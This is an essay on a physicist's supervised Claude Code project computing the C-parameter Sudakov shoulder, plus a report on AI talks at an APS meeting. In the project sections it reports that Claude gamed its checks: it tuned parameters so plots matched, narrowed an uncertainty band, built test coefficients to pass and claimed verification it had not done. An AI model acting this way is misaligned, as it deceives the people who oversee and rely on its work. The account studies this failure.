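H, the hard function, describes the production of the quark, antiquark and gluon at the full collision energy Q. Each J, a jet function, describes how one of those particles spreads into a jet, at an energy of about Q√δ. S, the soft function, describes low-energy radiation between the jets, at about Qδ. The symbol ⊗ means adding up all the ways the parts can combine to give a particular δ. The large logarithms come from the ratios between these three energies. Each function involves only one energy, so theorists can calculate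 it at that energy without large logarithms. They then use a differential equation to bring all the functions to a common energy. Solving that equation adds up the logarithms.

In 2022 Schwartz, Arindam Bhattacharya and Xiaoyuan Zhang had used this approach for two related measures, thrust and heavy jet mass. *NNLL Resummation of Sudakov Shoulder Logarithms in the Heavy Jet Mass Distribution* (Bhattacharya, Michel and colleagues, 2023), which Schwartz also co-wrote, then took the heavy jet mass calculation one level further. The C-parameter was the obvious next case and a typical problem for a second-year graduate student (G2).

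### The rules and the plan

Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could do the calculation himself and so check every step. He reasoned that a model that could not solve a problem of this kind had no chance of solving the open-ended ones that older students tackle. He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, including the factorisation formula, a comparison with earlier results, a check against simulated collisions and a final plot with uncertainties. He gave the prompt to all the leading models, and they "failed pitifully".

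He then set himself rules. He would give only text prompts to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which Claude can read and write files and run commands. He would not edit any files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if those models had also worked from text prompts alone. He wanted to know whether any set of prompts, like the instructions a supervisor gives a talented student, would lead to a good paper. This is easier than independent research, because a prompt can contain a lot of physics.

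Models tend to lose track of long projects, so Schwartz started with organisation. He asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for separate plans, had the models merge the best parts, and told Claude to divide the result into detailed steps. The final plan had 102 tasks in seven stages:

1. the geometry of the edge
2. the second-order logarithms
3. the factorisation theorem
4. the "anomalous dimensions", numbers that govern how each part changes with energy
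5. the resummation
6. matching the result to the ordinary series
7. documentation

Claude wrote the result of each task in a separate file and a summary for each stage. Before starting a new task, it read its earlier summaries, so it could look up results instead of keeping the whole project in its working memory. Schwartz thought this helped enormously. Each stage took 15 to 35 minutes, and the first pass through the plan took about two and a half hours.

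Even this pass needed supervision. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. It later crashed in the middle of a task and lost its place, and it tried to merge two tasks into one. Schwartz told it to do one task at a time and let him look at each summary.

The project took 270 sessions and 110 drafts, according to the Anthropic post. Claude read about 27.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and wrote about 8.6 million. The simulations ran for about 40 hours on Schwartz's own computer, and he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. The post also lists 51,248 messages. Schwartz cannot have typed more than a small share of them, since typing them all while supervising would have meant sending one about every four seconds. Most must have passed between Claude and the program as Claude read files and ran commands.

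### A draft that looked finished

Schwartz had left the numerical work until after this first pass. Claude compiled EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates these collisions to second order, and wrote scripts to analyse the output. It ran the program well but made simple mistakes, such as wrong factors of two and histogram bin widths. After a few attempts, its formula agreed with the simulation.

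By the end of the third day Claude had completed 65 tasks and turned them into a 20-page paper with equations, plots and references. Its first draft read like notes, and Claude kept leaving out its own results. Before each new section Schwartz had it go through the task files one by one, which often revealed formulas in the paper that did not match the notes.

The version of 22 December is online as Schwartz (2025), *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder*. It has grown to about 70 pages and looks like a normal paper in the field, but some of its algebra is wrong. The correct formula for C at the Mercedes point is 6/27 divided by 8/27, which gives 3/4. The draft leaves out the division by 8/27 and prints 6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 × 3 = 3/4. The first equality is false because the product on the left is 2/9, and the second is false because 2/9 × 3 is 2/3.

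This slip began in the notes on Catani and Webber that Anthropic hosts. Claude wrote the same formula there without its denominator, tested it and got 6/9. It then wrote "Wait, let me recalculate" and found 3/4 from the full formula, but it left the false version in the file, marked for checking in a later task. By 22 December the faulty line was in the paper, with the correct answer added at the end. The error was harmless because everyone in the field knows where the edge is, but the same habit did more damage where nobody knew the answer in advance.

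### Plots made to match

Schwartz found the first serious problem when he finally read the draft and asked Claude whether it contained all the results from the task files. Claude replied that one of the paper's formulas was wrong. Schwartz then questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude answered that it had been "just masking the problem". Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the mistakes that made them differ.

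Schwartz wrote that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The behavior can be explained without assuming that Claude hoped for anything. Matching curves were the visible sign of success, and changing a parameter is a quicker way to make curves match than finding an error in a derivation. Most of the underlying mistakes were minor, and Claude could fix them once Schwartz pointed them out. After a couple more days of corrections, Claude reported no further errors however often he asked.

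Schwartz then had Claude make the main plot, with a band showing the prediction's uncertainty. Theorists estimate this uncertainty by varying the energies at which they evaluate the hard, jet and soft functions. An exact answer would not depend on these energies, so the amount an approximate answer changes gives an idea of how much the approximation leaves out. Schwartz had asked for all three variations, but Claude decided that the hard variation made the band too wide and dropped it. Claude then decided that the curve was not smooth enough and altered it.

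The result looked as such a plot should, but Schwartz came to think it looked too good. He then realised he would have to check every step himself. He added that he would have had to do the same for a student's first project, but that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. The band in the final paper does include the hard variation. It covers the range of results from a grid of several hundred combinations of settings, and is about 15–20% either way near the shoulder. According to Schwartz, the final plot looks much like the faked one, so even an expert could not have told them apart by eye.

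### Errors in the physics

Another mistake concerned low-energy gluons. An early draft said in two places that such a gluon raises C in simple proportion to its energy, whatever its direction. Schwartz thought the setup looked off and told Claude to derive it again from scratch. Claude traced the claim to the two lines, found that neither had any derivation behind it, and worked out the correct form. A gluon with energy ω and momentum k out of the plane raises C by

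$$\delta C=\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{k^2}{\omega Q}$$

The dependence on k is quadratic. A gluon has its full effect when it flies straight out of the plane and no effect when it stays in the plane. Schwartz's draft of 22 December already has this right. The new formula led to an integral that Claude could not do, so Schwartz took it to GPT, which solved it. Claude then put the solution into the paper.

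That draft still contained the most serious error. The factorisation formula, on which every later result depended, used the wrong jet functions. Claude had adopted the standard ones, which account only for a jet's total mass. These are correct for heavy jet mass, and *Heavy Jet Mass in Hadronic Higgs Decays* (2026) uses them for that purpose. But when a jet splits in two, the effect on C depends on the direction of the split as well as on the mass. C does not rise above 3/4 if the two fragments separate within the plane of the event, and the effect is greatest if they separate at right angles to it.

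The mistake goes back to the first task in the plan. In Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, Claude took notes on the 2022 paper and listed what should carry over to the C-parameter. The list includes the hard function and the jet functions, which Claude described as "observable-independent", meaning the same for every measure of an event's shape. This is true only of the hard function. The assumption appears in the December draft as a "key simplification". The list also included the 2022 paper's way of dividing up the low-energy radiation, which was wrong for the C-parameter too, but Claude had corrected that by then.

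A gluon that has very little energy and lies close to one of the jets can be treated as soft radiation or as part of the jet, and the two treatments should agree. The clue in the draft was that they disagreed for such a gluon in the plane, which left C unchanged in the soft function but raised it in the jet function.

Schwartz also missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and it took him hours to work out what was wrong. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it should "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles". Claude did so, corrected the factorisation formula and recalculated everything that depended on it. Schwartz had kept to his rule of giving only text prompts, but this prompt contained the diagnosis, which was the hard part.

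### Checks that failed to catch them

Two checks had seemed to confirm the wrong jet functions. The December draft gives the same logarithms in B(C) that Catani and Webber found in 1997, and reports that they agree with EVENT2. In the corrected calculation, the jet and soft functions each contribute terms in ln 3, which cancel in B(C). Comparing with the known logarithms therefore tests a combination of the parts, and errors in one part can offset errors in another and go unnoticed.

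The second confirmation was worse, because it had not really taken place. The energy at which theorists join the parts together is arbitrary, so the final prediction must not depend on it. This condition fixes the soft function's anomalous dimension once those of the hard and jet functions are known. The Schwartz draft says a direct calculation gave 12C_F + 2β0, as the condition required, and calls this a "nontrivial check". The final paper has 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3, which does not contain β0. The draft had added contributions from the hard and jet functions that should have cancelled. The condition therefore gave a wrong value, and Claude's supposedly independent calculation produced the same one.

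Schwartz ran into the same problem when he asked Claude to verify that its resummed formula gave the right second-order terms. It kept writing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. When he challenged one, Claude conceded that it had constructed the coefficients to satisfy the condition it was supposed to be testing.

Some of the programs had a related fault. When Schwartz told Claude how to code a more accurate version of the resummation, it replaced the paper's formula with a simpler one based on other examples. The simpler formula multiplied the second-order logarithms by an exponential factor. When that factor equals 1, the formula automatically reduces to those logarithms, so it can pass a test of that limit even if the physics is wrong. Schwartz spent hours debugging before Claude admitted the shortcut.

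Schwartz made more progress when he specified the checks himself. He told Claude to check that the answer did not depend on arbitrary energies, that it reduced to the ordinary series in the right limit, and that it passed the other standard tests in his field. Claude had been unable to identify these checks itself, but it could carry out each one in about five minutes, and each one exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Getting the results right took about a week.

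During that week he also had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and gave the details to GPT and Gemini. The models caught many of one another's errors, and Schwartz took agreement between all three as a good sign. But when he went through the work himself, he found a few places where all three had missed terms. One involved MS-bar, a standard way of removing infinities. Theorists do the calculation in slightly fewer than four dimensions, so that an infinity appears as a separate term, and then subtract that term along with certain constants that always accompany it. All three models did the subtraction incorrectly, leaving a stray log(4π).

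Hsu had also relied on agreement between models, with a worse outcome. Schwartz had an advantage because he had done two closely related calculations and knew what each part of this one should look like. He had no test as decisive as the recursion used to check the gluon formula, so confidence in the paper depends heavily on his own line-by-line review.

The writing needed a similar review. Schwartz found what he called "zombie sections", passages that Claude had forgotten and left in the text, along with repetitions, inconsistent notation and guesses presented as derivations. At one point the draft derived its general formula from an equation that holds only for three particles. Claude could fix each fault once Schwartz had described it. The final changes, to style and the placement of plot labels, took many requests but little thought.

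### What Claude did well and badly

Schwartz was impressed that Claude produced version after version and hundreds of test plots without complaint. It was good at basic calculus and algebra, such as setting up integrals, changing variables and checking factors. It wrote working code in Python, Fortran and Mathematica and spared him the usual trouble with missing libraries and incompatible versions. It could also combine results from many papers, though he advises checking the authors, title and journal of each reference in its bibliography.

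Schwartz listed several weaknesses in Claude's work. If a project used an unusual convention, Claude kept going back to the textbook one, even after he had made it write the right one down. It said it had verified things when it had not. It also tended to stop checking after finding one error, and over longer stretches it lost track of the goal. Its plots needed constant attention to fonts, colours and labels. If he pressed it hard, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify that answer.

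He found partial remedies for some of these. In a file of instructions that Claude read at the start of its work, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency", which it used to skip steps, and told it to show the calculation or say "I don't know". He also asked it to check repeatedly until it found nothing new. But the last weakness on his list was that Claude gives way under pressure, so repeated requests may lead it to report errors that are not there, and someone who could not do the physics would have no way to tell when to stop asking.

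Schwartz concluded that Claude was working at the level of a second-year graduate student and that it lacked taste. The comparison fits the problem Claude worked on better than it fits the mistakes Claude made. A second-year student might well copy a jet function from an earlier paper, but few would narrow an uncertainty band to improve a plot and then say the work had been checked, as Claude did.

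### What the finished paper adds

The paper gives the first calculation of the C-parameter's shoulder to next-to-leading logarithmic accuracy. It contains a new factorisation theorem and previously unpublished jet and soft functions. The predicted distribution crosses C = 3/4 without the infinite spike. In one respect the problem was easier than heavy jet mass, because the C-parameter's resummed formula does not have the unphysical singularity that Bhattacharya and colleagues had to remove from the heavy jet mass formula with a different mathematical method.

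The strongest numerical evidence is a comparison with EVENT2. The paper subtracts the predicted logarithms from the simulated distribution, separately for each of the three combinations of constants in the distribution. If a prediction were wrong, the remainder would still rise or fall sharply near the edge, but in all three cases it levels off smoothly. As the December draft showed, this comparison alone cannot confirm each part of the theorem, but together with the other consistency conditions it is a serious test.

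Schwartz says experiments can test the paper's predictions, but for now that will be hard. Few of the collisions recorded at LEP, the electron–positron collider that ran at CERN until 2000, had C above 3/4. The calculation also leaves out the effects of quarks and gluons turning into the particles that detectors measure. By the paper's estimate, these effects become significant when δ falls below about 0.03, where the logarithms are largest and resummation matters most. The paper suggests that a future collider could provide precise tests.

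A few inconsistencies of the familiar kind remained in the paper. The main text gives the product of two jet directions, a number that enters the soft function, as 3, while an appendix gives the correct value, 3/2. The derivation of the jets' contribution defines an angle so that zero means out of the plane, then a few lines later treats zero as in the plane. The final formula there is right, and averaging over all angles gives the same answer either way, so the results are unaffected. But the jets' contribution is the quantity that was wrong in December, and a reader who tried to follow its derivation would get stuck.

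The paper credits Claude with all the calculations, including the soft function, and thanks GPT and Gemini for "helpful contributions". This slightly overstates Claude's role, because GPT solved the hardest integral in the soft function.

Eleven weeks after the paper was published, Schwartz reported a flood of emails and invitations to speak. He said that other physicists were using the result and that a follow-up project was comparing it with data. He did not mention a journal or an independent recalculation. In July 2026 *Heavy Jet Mass in Hadronic Higgs Decays* applied the same kind of shoulder resummation to jets from the Higgs boson, but for the measure that Schwartz and his colleagues had worked out without Claude.

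Schwartz called the paper perhaps the most important he had written, "not for the physics, but for the method". That seems fair, since the result itself is a solid technical advance on a narrow question. By March he was using language models in all his research, but he had dropped the rule against touching the files. He had also gone back to writing his papers himself, because he enjoys it and it helps him think.

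## The arguments made in Denver, March 2026

The careers session consisted of four talks and a panel discussion. The programme, APS's *Navigating the AI Revolution*, lists Malachi Schram first, with a talk on AI's progress from narrow tools to autonomous systems. Hilary Egan's talk came closest to the career advice advertised in the session's title. Her abstract, *From Physics Research to AI Impact*, offers lessons from her move out of astrophysics. As a graduate student in Colorado, she studied how stars affect their planets. She then went into applied AI at a national energy laboratory, where she worked on automated laboratories, the energy use of data centres and surrogate models, which are quick approximations of slow computer simulations.

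Schwartz spoke third and was less reassuring. In the abstract of his talk, *10,000 Einsteins*, he wrote that language models already rivalled strong undergraduates and in many ways worked like capable graduate researchers, so the roles of scientists and teachers would have to change. One of his slides, which Chua photographed, read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." He had been giving talks under much the same title since August 2024, including a public lecture at the Aspen Center for Physics. His slides for an early version, *10,000 Einsteins* (2024), contain the figures behind several of his Denver claims.

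### Tenfold growth

Schwartz measured the intelligence of language models by their number of parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. He told the audience that the machines were growing about tenfold each year while people were "not growing much smarter". In 2024 he had compared parameters with synapses, the junctions between brain cells, and put the number of synapses in a human brain at about 150 trillion. He estimated that biological intelligence doubles every million years. On those figures, machine intelligence grows more than three million times as fast. He concluded that it would soon surpass human intelligence even if it grew much more slowly.

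Schwartz's list of models doesn't show steady growth, though. It starts with 94 million parameters in 2018 and reaches 175 billion in 2020, an increase of about 43 times a year. The next model, from 2022, has 540 billion, so the count less than doubled each year. Rapid growth resumes only with the figure of 170 trillion for GPT-4, which Schwartz marked with a question mark. OpenAI has never published the model's size.

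Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of ability. The slides put GPT-3.5 level with a cat's brain, but GPT-3.5 could write a passable essay and could not cross a cluttered room to catch a mouse. Schwartz also cited an estimate that better algorithms double the effective power of language models every 6 to 14 months, with network size and training data held fixed. A model can therefore improve greatly without growing, so a parameter count may understate progress as easily as exaggerate it.

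It makes more sense to measure what the models can do. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. The improvement is fast and persistent, as Schwartz said, but he had no good basis for the factor of ten. The scale has no natural zero, so nobody can convert 14 points into a multiple of intelligence, and it doesn't mark the point at which models overtake people.

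Someone who saw the talk raised a different objection in a comment on *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a blog post by the physicist Douglas Natelson. The commenter expected progress to stop once the people training the models could no longer outsmart them. Schwartz's 2024 slides contain a reply, the chess program AlphaZero, which became superhuman by playing against itself. It needed no smarter teacher because the rules of chess determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is correct.

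Much of physics has no such way to check answers. Egan told APS News that AI lacks the "rapid feedback loops" and large volumes of data needed to learn to predict the results of complex experiments. Egan's argument is better than the commenter's because it helps predict where progress might slow down. Models could go far beyond their trainers in subjects where answers are quick to check and still improve slowly where each check takes a month of laboratory work.

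Matthew Foster, commenting under Natelson's post, argued that basic limits on computation prevent language models, like any other ordinary computer program, from solving most complex problems directly. Another commenter gave the example of an exact calculation for interacting particles on a small lattice, which needs a matrix with about a billion rows for 12 particles and about 10²² rows for 27. Even if computing capacity grew tenfold every year, going from 12 particles to 27 would take 13 years, counting only the rows. A clever method might avoid the matrix, and physicists have found such methods for many one-dimensional systems, but Foster thought it unclear whether useful shortcuts exist in higher dimensions.

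### Ten thousand Einsteins

The title of Schwartz's talk comes from a claim about bell curves. If the talent of physicists follows one, he said, AI could push the curve upwards and give the world 10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one. The 2024 slides show the curves without a calculation, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose that one person in ten billion has Einstein's talent, and that ten billion people get the chance to show it. The expected number of Einsteins is then

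$$N=10^{10}\,\bigl[1-\Phi(t-s)\bigr]$$

Here t is Einstein's level of talent, and s is how far AI moves everyone up. Both are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a population is spread. Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. Without AI, s is 0, and N is 1 if t is about 6.4. For N to be 10,000, one person in a million has to reach Einstein's level. That happens when t − s is about 4.75, so a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations is enough.

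That shift would put the average person where roughly the top 5% stand now. It has such a dramatic effect on the number of Einsteins because a normal curve thins out very quickly at the far end:

| Level, in standard deviations above the average | People above it now | People above it after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 35% | 15 times |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 120 | about 260 times |
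| 6.4 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 times |

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on talent in physics being a single quantity that follows a normal curve out to more than six standard deviations. Nobody can check this, because an Einstein appears only once a century. It also depends on AI helping everyone equally, and Schwartz's own evidence suggests otherwise. He cited a 2023 Harvard Business School study of consultants in which AI improved the work of the weaker half by 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. He called AI a "skill-leveler" because it made mediocre consultants as good as the best.

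A tool that levels skill narrows the distribution of ability as well as raising the average, and the number of Einsteins is extremely sensitive to the width of that distribution. If AI raised the average by 1.6 standard deviations and shrank the spread by a quarter, the average physicist would be much better than before, but the world would have just over one Einstein a century. The narrower spread would cancel nearly all the extra Einsteins that the higher average alone would produce.

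Schwartz's December calculation with Claude suggests the opposite. Only someone who already knew the subject could tell that the jet functions were wrong, so an expert got far more out of the model than a beginner would have. If AI helps the ablest people most, the curve gets wider and the figure of 10,000 is too low. The claim depends on which effect is stronger among the very best physicists, which a study of consultants can't establish.

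More talent also may not lead to proportionally more discoveries. Einstein's talent mattered so much partly because physics had problems ready for someone like him, and 10,000 people of the same ability might often duplicate one another's discoveries. An anonymous commenter on Natelson's post noted that tools have been expanding what physics students can do for a century. A second-year student with a modern computer and telescope can solve problems that were out of reach for one in 1926. Physics has gained a great deal from these tools, but it is hard to argue that their effect has been equivalent to adding thousands of Einsteins.

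The 2024 slides include another curve, further to the right, for AI working without people. If Schwartz is right about that curve, the calculations about assisted humans hardly matter, and the question becomes whether anyone could understand what AI finds. He suggested in Denver that people may be incapable of understanding a theory of everything, just as a cat will never understand chess. In 2024 he had argued that humans can hold only five to nine concepts in mind at once and that they picture things in two dimensions because they have eyes.

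The comparison with cats shows that minds have limits, but not that a theory of everything is beyond human minds. People also extend their memories with notation and computers, which lets physicists calculate in ten dimensions that none of them can picture.

Some evidence came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that stay hard even when an approximate answer will do. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She called the central construction "some alien craziness" and thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

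David Harvey, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, had a similar experience with a new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. He had co-written the previous record-holder, so few people were better prepared. Harvey reported in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that two weeks of very hard work had taken him through only a small fraction of the argument. Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to take in the whole paper in a few minutes. But Harvey did make progress by repeatedly questioning Claude until parts of the argument became clear, which a cat could not do with chess. For now, the difficulty looks more like a shortage of time and good explanations than a permanent limit.

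### The consensus answer

Ginsberg's abstract, *Beyond the Hype*, begins with Yogi Berra's joke that it's tough to make predictions, especially about the future. Ginsberg, who learned physics from Roger Penrose and Kip Thorne, proposed to discuss where AI was likely to go over the next decade.

He argued that language models give "the consensus response to hard questions", whereas physicists are at their best when they disagree with the consensus. Chua reported that he called AI incapable of such disagreement, but APS News quoted him as calling language models "currently" incapable of it, which limits the claim to the models of March 2026.

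There was good reason to expect this weakness, because a language model learns by predicting the next word in existing text and so tends to favor the answer that most people give. Simona Mei, the galaxy researcher, worried that solving a problem sometimes depends on a fact that is "not repeated many times". Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, told APS News that chatbots flatter users about how novel their ideas are, which makes them a poor guide to what others have already done. Natelson wrote that a colleague had found the models much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions.

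The evidence in March was already mixed. The model that helped Alex Lupsasca with his pulsar equation had used a very rarely repeated identity from a 1950s Norwegian journal. But finding a forgotten identity is easier than contradicting what experts believe, and the models had no well-known success at the latter.

One came from multiplication seven months later. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two numbers of n digits take about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough. For a million digits, n² is a trillion and n log n is about 20 million.

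Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed the conjecture in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. They turned the problem into a set of Fourier transforms, which rewrite a list of digits as a mixture of waves. Multiplying two numbers mixes all their digits together, but after the transform a computer can multiply the two lists entry by entry and then convert the result back. Most experts thought multiplication could not get any faster. Joshua Cooper, a mathematician at the University of South Carolina, told Communications of the ACM that the field had reached "what people believe is the truth".

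OpenAI's model found a faster method. The number of steps fell from n log n to

$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=2^{-182}$$

The difference is negligible in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new method would be twice as fast only if log n were itself a number about 6 × 10⁵⁴ binary digits long. Aaronson saw no direct practical use for any of the October results. But the theoretical question was whether n log n is a lower bound, and the new method shows that it is not. Harvey considered the gap "gobsmackingly enormous", because earlier improvements had removed factors that grow far more slowly. He wrote that, unlike this result, most of the other astonishing results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

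The same release broke the n log n barrier for the Fourier transform, which had stood since the 1960s. By 24 November OpenAI had found the actual limit in the standard theoretical model, with a computer-checkable proof. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) gives the limit as n times the square root of log n, up to arbitrarily small powers of log n.

Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently, given a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, the opposite of what most people in the field expected. Three weeks later the company published a disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that theorists had used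 the hypothesis since 1999 to show that many other problems are hard.

The minimum time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, grows roughly as n to some power. In November the model proved that the power is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" over the decades that it was 2.

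Without the word "currently", Ginsberg's claim was wrong by October 2026. The version with "currently" may well have been fair when he made it, but the limit it described lasted only months. Harvey found that the new algorithm builds directly on his own work, so it wasn't a complete break with what people knew, and neither is most original research by humans.

The test has a serious limitation as evidence about physics. In mathematics, a correct proof settles a question no matter how many people expected the opposite. A physicist who rejects the usual explanation of dark matter has no such proof to offer and may wait decades for an experiment. A model could therefore be very good at overturning consensus in mathematics and still have little to guide it when physicists disagree.

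### Who asks the questions

Ginsberg also argued that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and "at least so far, 100% our domain". He rejected Schwartz's picture of humans losing ground exponentially. The October results do little to weaken his argument about asking questions, because the model answered questions that people had already asked.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that a result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow likewise put the success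 rate at under 10% of the problems "given to it".

Harvey also drew this distinction, writing that an automated system could now do the part of mathematical research that involves "solving hard problems" far better than any human. Aaronson thought that everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as his wife. Moshkovitz could imagine a mathematics that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could check those ideas and carry them out. Ginsberg hoped for a similar future in physics.

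Yet some questions take little imagination to ask. Once Harvey knew that multiplication could beat n log n, he posed a new open problem, which was to find the smallest possible power of the logarithm. He proposed calling it the "exponent of integer multiplication". The question is a good one, but almost any mathematician would ask it after seeing the result, and a model probably could too. OpenAI's model answered the corresponding question for the Fourier transform five weeks after his note. The public record doesn't show how much guidance the model usually had, because OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

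Models have also begun to rank existing questions by importance. Leech and colleagues compared the release with an AI-ranked list of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics and found 90 of them among the results. Ranking existing questions is much easier than inventing a good one, but it is part of the same skill, and Ginsberg's "100%" excludes partial progress.

Schwartz did not disagree with Ginsberg about the models of March 2026, writing in his essay for Anthropic that they had "no clue what an interesting problem is yet". He called the missing ability taste, meaning a sense of which directions might prove fruitful before anyone has tried them. When problems are hard to solve, the person who finds the solution gets the glory, but Schwartz argued that if machines make solutions plentiful, taste will distinguish great work. He told the Denver audience that choosing problems was the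 fundamental thing humans could do that AI had not yet mastered, and that once someone had stated a problem clearly, the solution would be "almost automatic".

That last remark was a prediction, since his own clearly stated problem had needed 50 to 60 hours of supervision three months earlier. It also separates choosing a problem from solving it too sharply. Schwartz's essay describes how advanced students sometimes discover halfway through that they have been asking the wrong question. Taste is needed at that stage too, and a person who only writes the opening prompt can't apply it then.

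His 2024 slides give more concrete criteria for an interesting question: it connects to nature, people can make progress on it, somebody else found it interesting, or it is related to something somebody else found interesting. The last two depend on other people's opinions, which a model trained on the literature ought to be good at learning, because citations and abstracts contain many clues about what physicists care about. This kind of taste may be easier to automate than Schwartz's description suggests. The literature is a much poorer guide to what Ginsberg valued, a physicist's ability to see something in a question that colleagues have dismissed.

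In the panel discussion, all four speakers seemed to agree that the human contribution to physics had to do with "taste", "creativity" or "asking good questions". Chua took good questions to be ones that humans find interesting. But the three terms differ in meaning, and there was little agreement about creativity. Ginsberg emphasised human creativity in his talk, whereas Schwartz wrote in his essay that language models are "profoundly creative", a claim Natelson called provocative.

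Schwartz had in mind a result reported in his 2024 slides, that GPT-4 did better than 99% of humans on the Torrance test. The test asks for things like unusual uses for a water bottle and the problems an invisible person might have. It rewards many varied and original ideas but doesn't measure whether any of them would hold up after six months of work. So Schwartz can consistently say that the models have plenty of creativity and no taste, but then what is left for humans can't be called "creativity".

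During the three hours, Schwartz and Ginsberg also independently predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade. If they are right, Ginsberg's defence of the human role could stop holding before new doctoral students find permanent jobs. A student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish around 2032 and, after a couple of postdoctoral posts, might be applying for those jobs around 2036.

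### Five years or ten

Schwartz gave several dates that spring for when AI would surpass human intelligence, and they aren't very consistent. In his talk, he predicted that language models would do so in five years, or by 2031. In the essay, published a few days later, he put AI that is "truly smarter than all of us" about ten years away. The essay's standard is higher, because AI must also outperform people in every domain. The five-year figure comes from Chua's paraphrase, so Schwartz may have qualified it.

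The two forecasts are compatible if "intelligence" in the talk meant something narrower, such as skill at solving problems that others have stated. But then machines could meet the five-year forecast without having taste, which Schwartz considers the most important part of a theorist's work. His ten-year prediction about good questions suggests that he had some such distinction in mind.

In a forecast that will be easier to judge, he also used "blunt extrapolation" to predict that language models would work at the level of a new physics PhD or a postdoc by March 2027. He thought they had reached the first-year graduate level in August 2025 and the second-year level that December. At four months for each year of graduate school, they would reach the sixth-year level around April 2027. The trend has only two points, both his own impressions, and extending it assumes that models will progress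 as quickly on the open-ended problems of the later years.

### The town hall and the interviews

The discussion at the society's town hall was much more practical. According to the programme, APS's *AI Town Hall*, the society wanted to describe its work on AI and hear from members. Jonathan Bagger of the APS introduced the meeting. Hal Finkel, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, was there to explain the Genesis mission, the federal programme to build AI systems for scientific research. The other two people on the programme deal with the rules of publishing and professional conduct.

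Rachel Burley, the society's chief publications officer, thought AI could make researchers, editors and reviewers more productive. She said it was "critically important" to the APS and its journals that a human stay involved and that scientific rigour back up AI's output. Demers, whose panel was working on a lasting APS position on AI, listed what physicists do and said that "none of this changes", no matter at which stage they use AI.

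Demers's list is hard to dispute as a statement of what physicists owe one another, but it was soon out of date in at least one respect as a description of how they work. The list included validation, and Harvey, probably one of the best-qualified people alive to validate the new multiplication algorithm, gave up on reading the paper. He had Claude explain the argument and concluded only that the result was plausible. He wanted a formal proof that a computer could check, with a human expert perhaps checking that it stated the right theorem. This would keep the same standard of proof but have machines do most of the work of meeting it.

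The attendees APS News interviewed were less divided than the speakers at the careers session. Several called themselves "cautiously optimistic", and nearly all said the speed of AI's improvement had surprised them most. Orit Peleg, who studies communication among bees and fireflies at the University of Colorado Boulder, credited AI with opening up a new field of quantitative research on animal behaviour. Dashun Wang of Northwestern University, speaking on another panel, called AI "airplanes for the mind", updating Steve Jobs's description of computers as bicycles. He used the comparison to stress the pilot's responsibilities.

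Abhijit Chakraborty, the postdoc at Virginia Tech, compared the tools to programming languages such as Python, which never put scientists out of work. But unlike Python, which does only what its user has written, a language model fills in the steps that the user left out, so it saves much more time and needs much more checking. Janelle Shane, a laser scientist who also writes humour about AI, thought physicists could help find "where the AI-shaped problem actually is".

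These few interviews don't measure opinion among the thousands of people at the summit. Most of the interviewees were also talking about tools they already used for coding or data analysis, whereas Schwartz and Ginsberg had been asked to look a whole career ahead. It is easy to be cautiously optimistic about tools that save a few hours of work.

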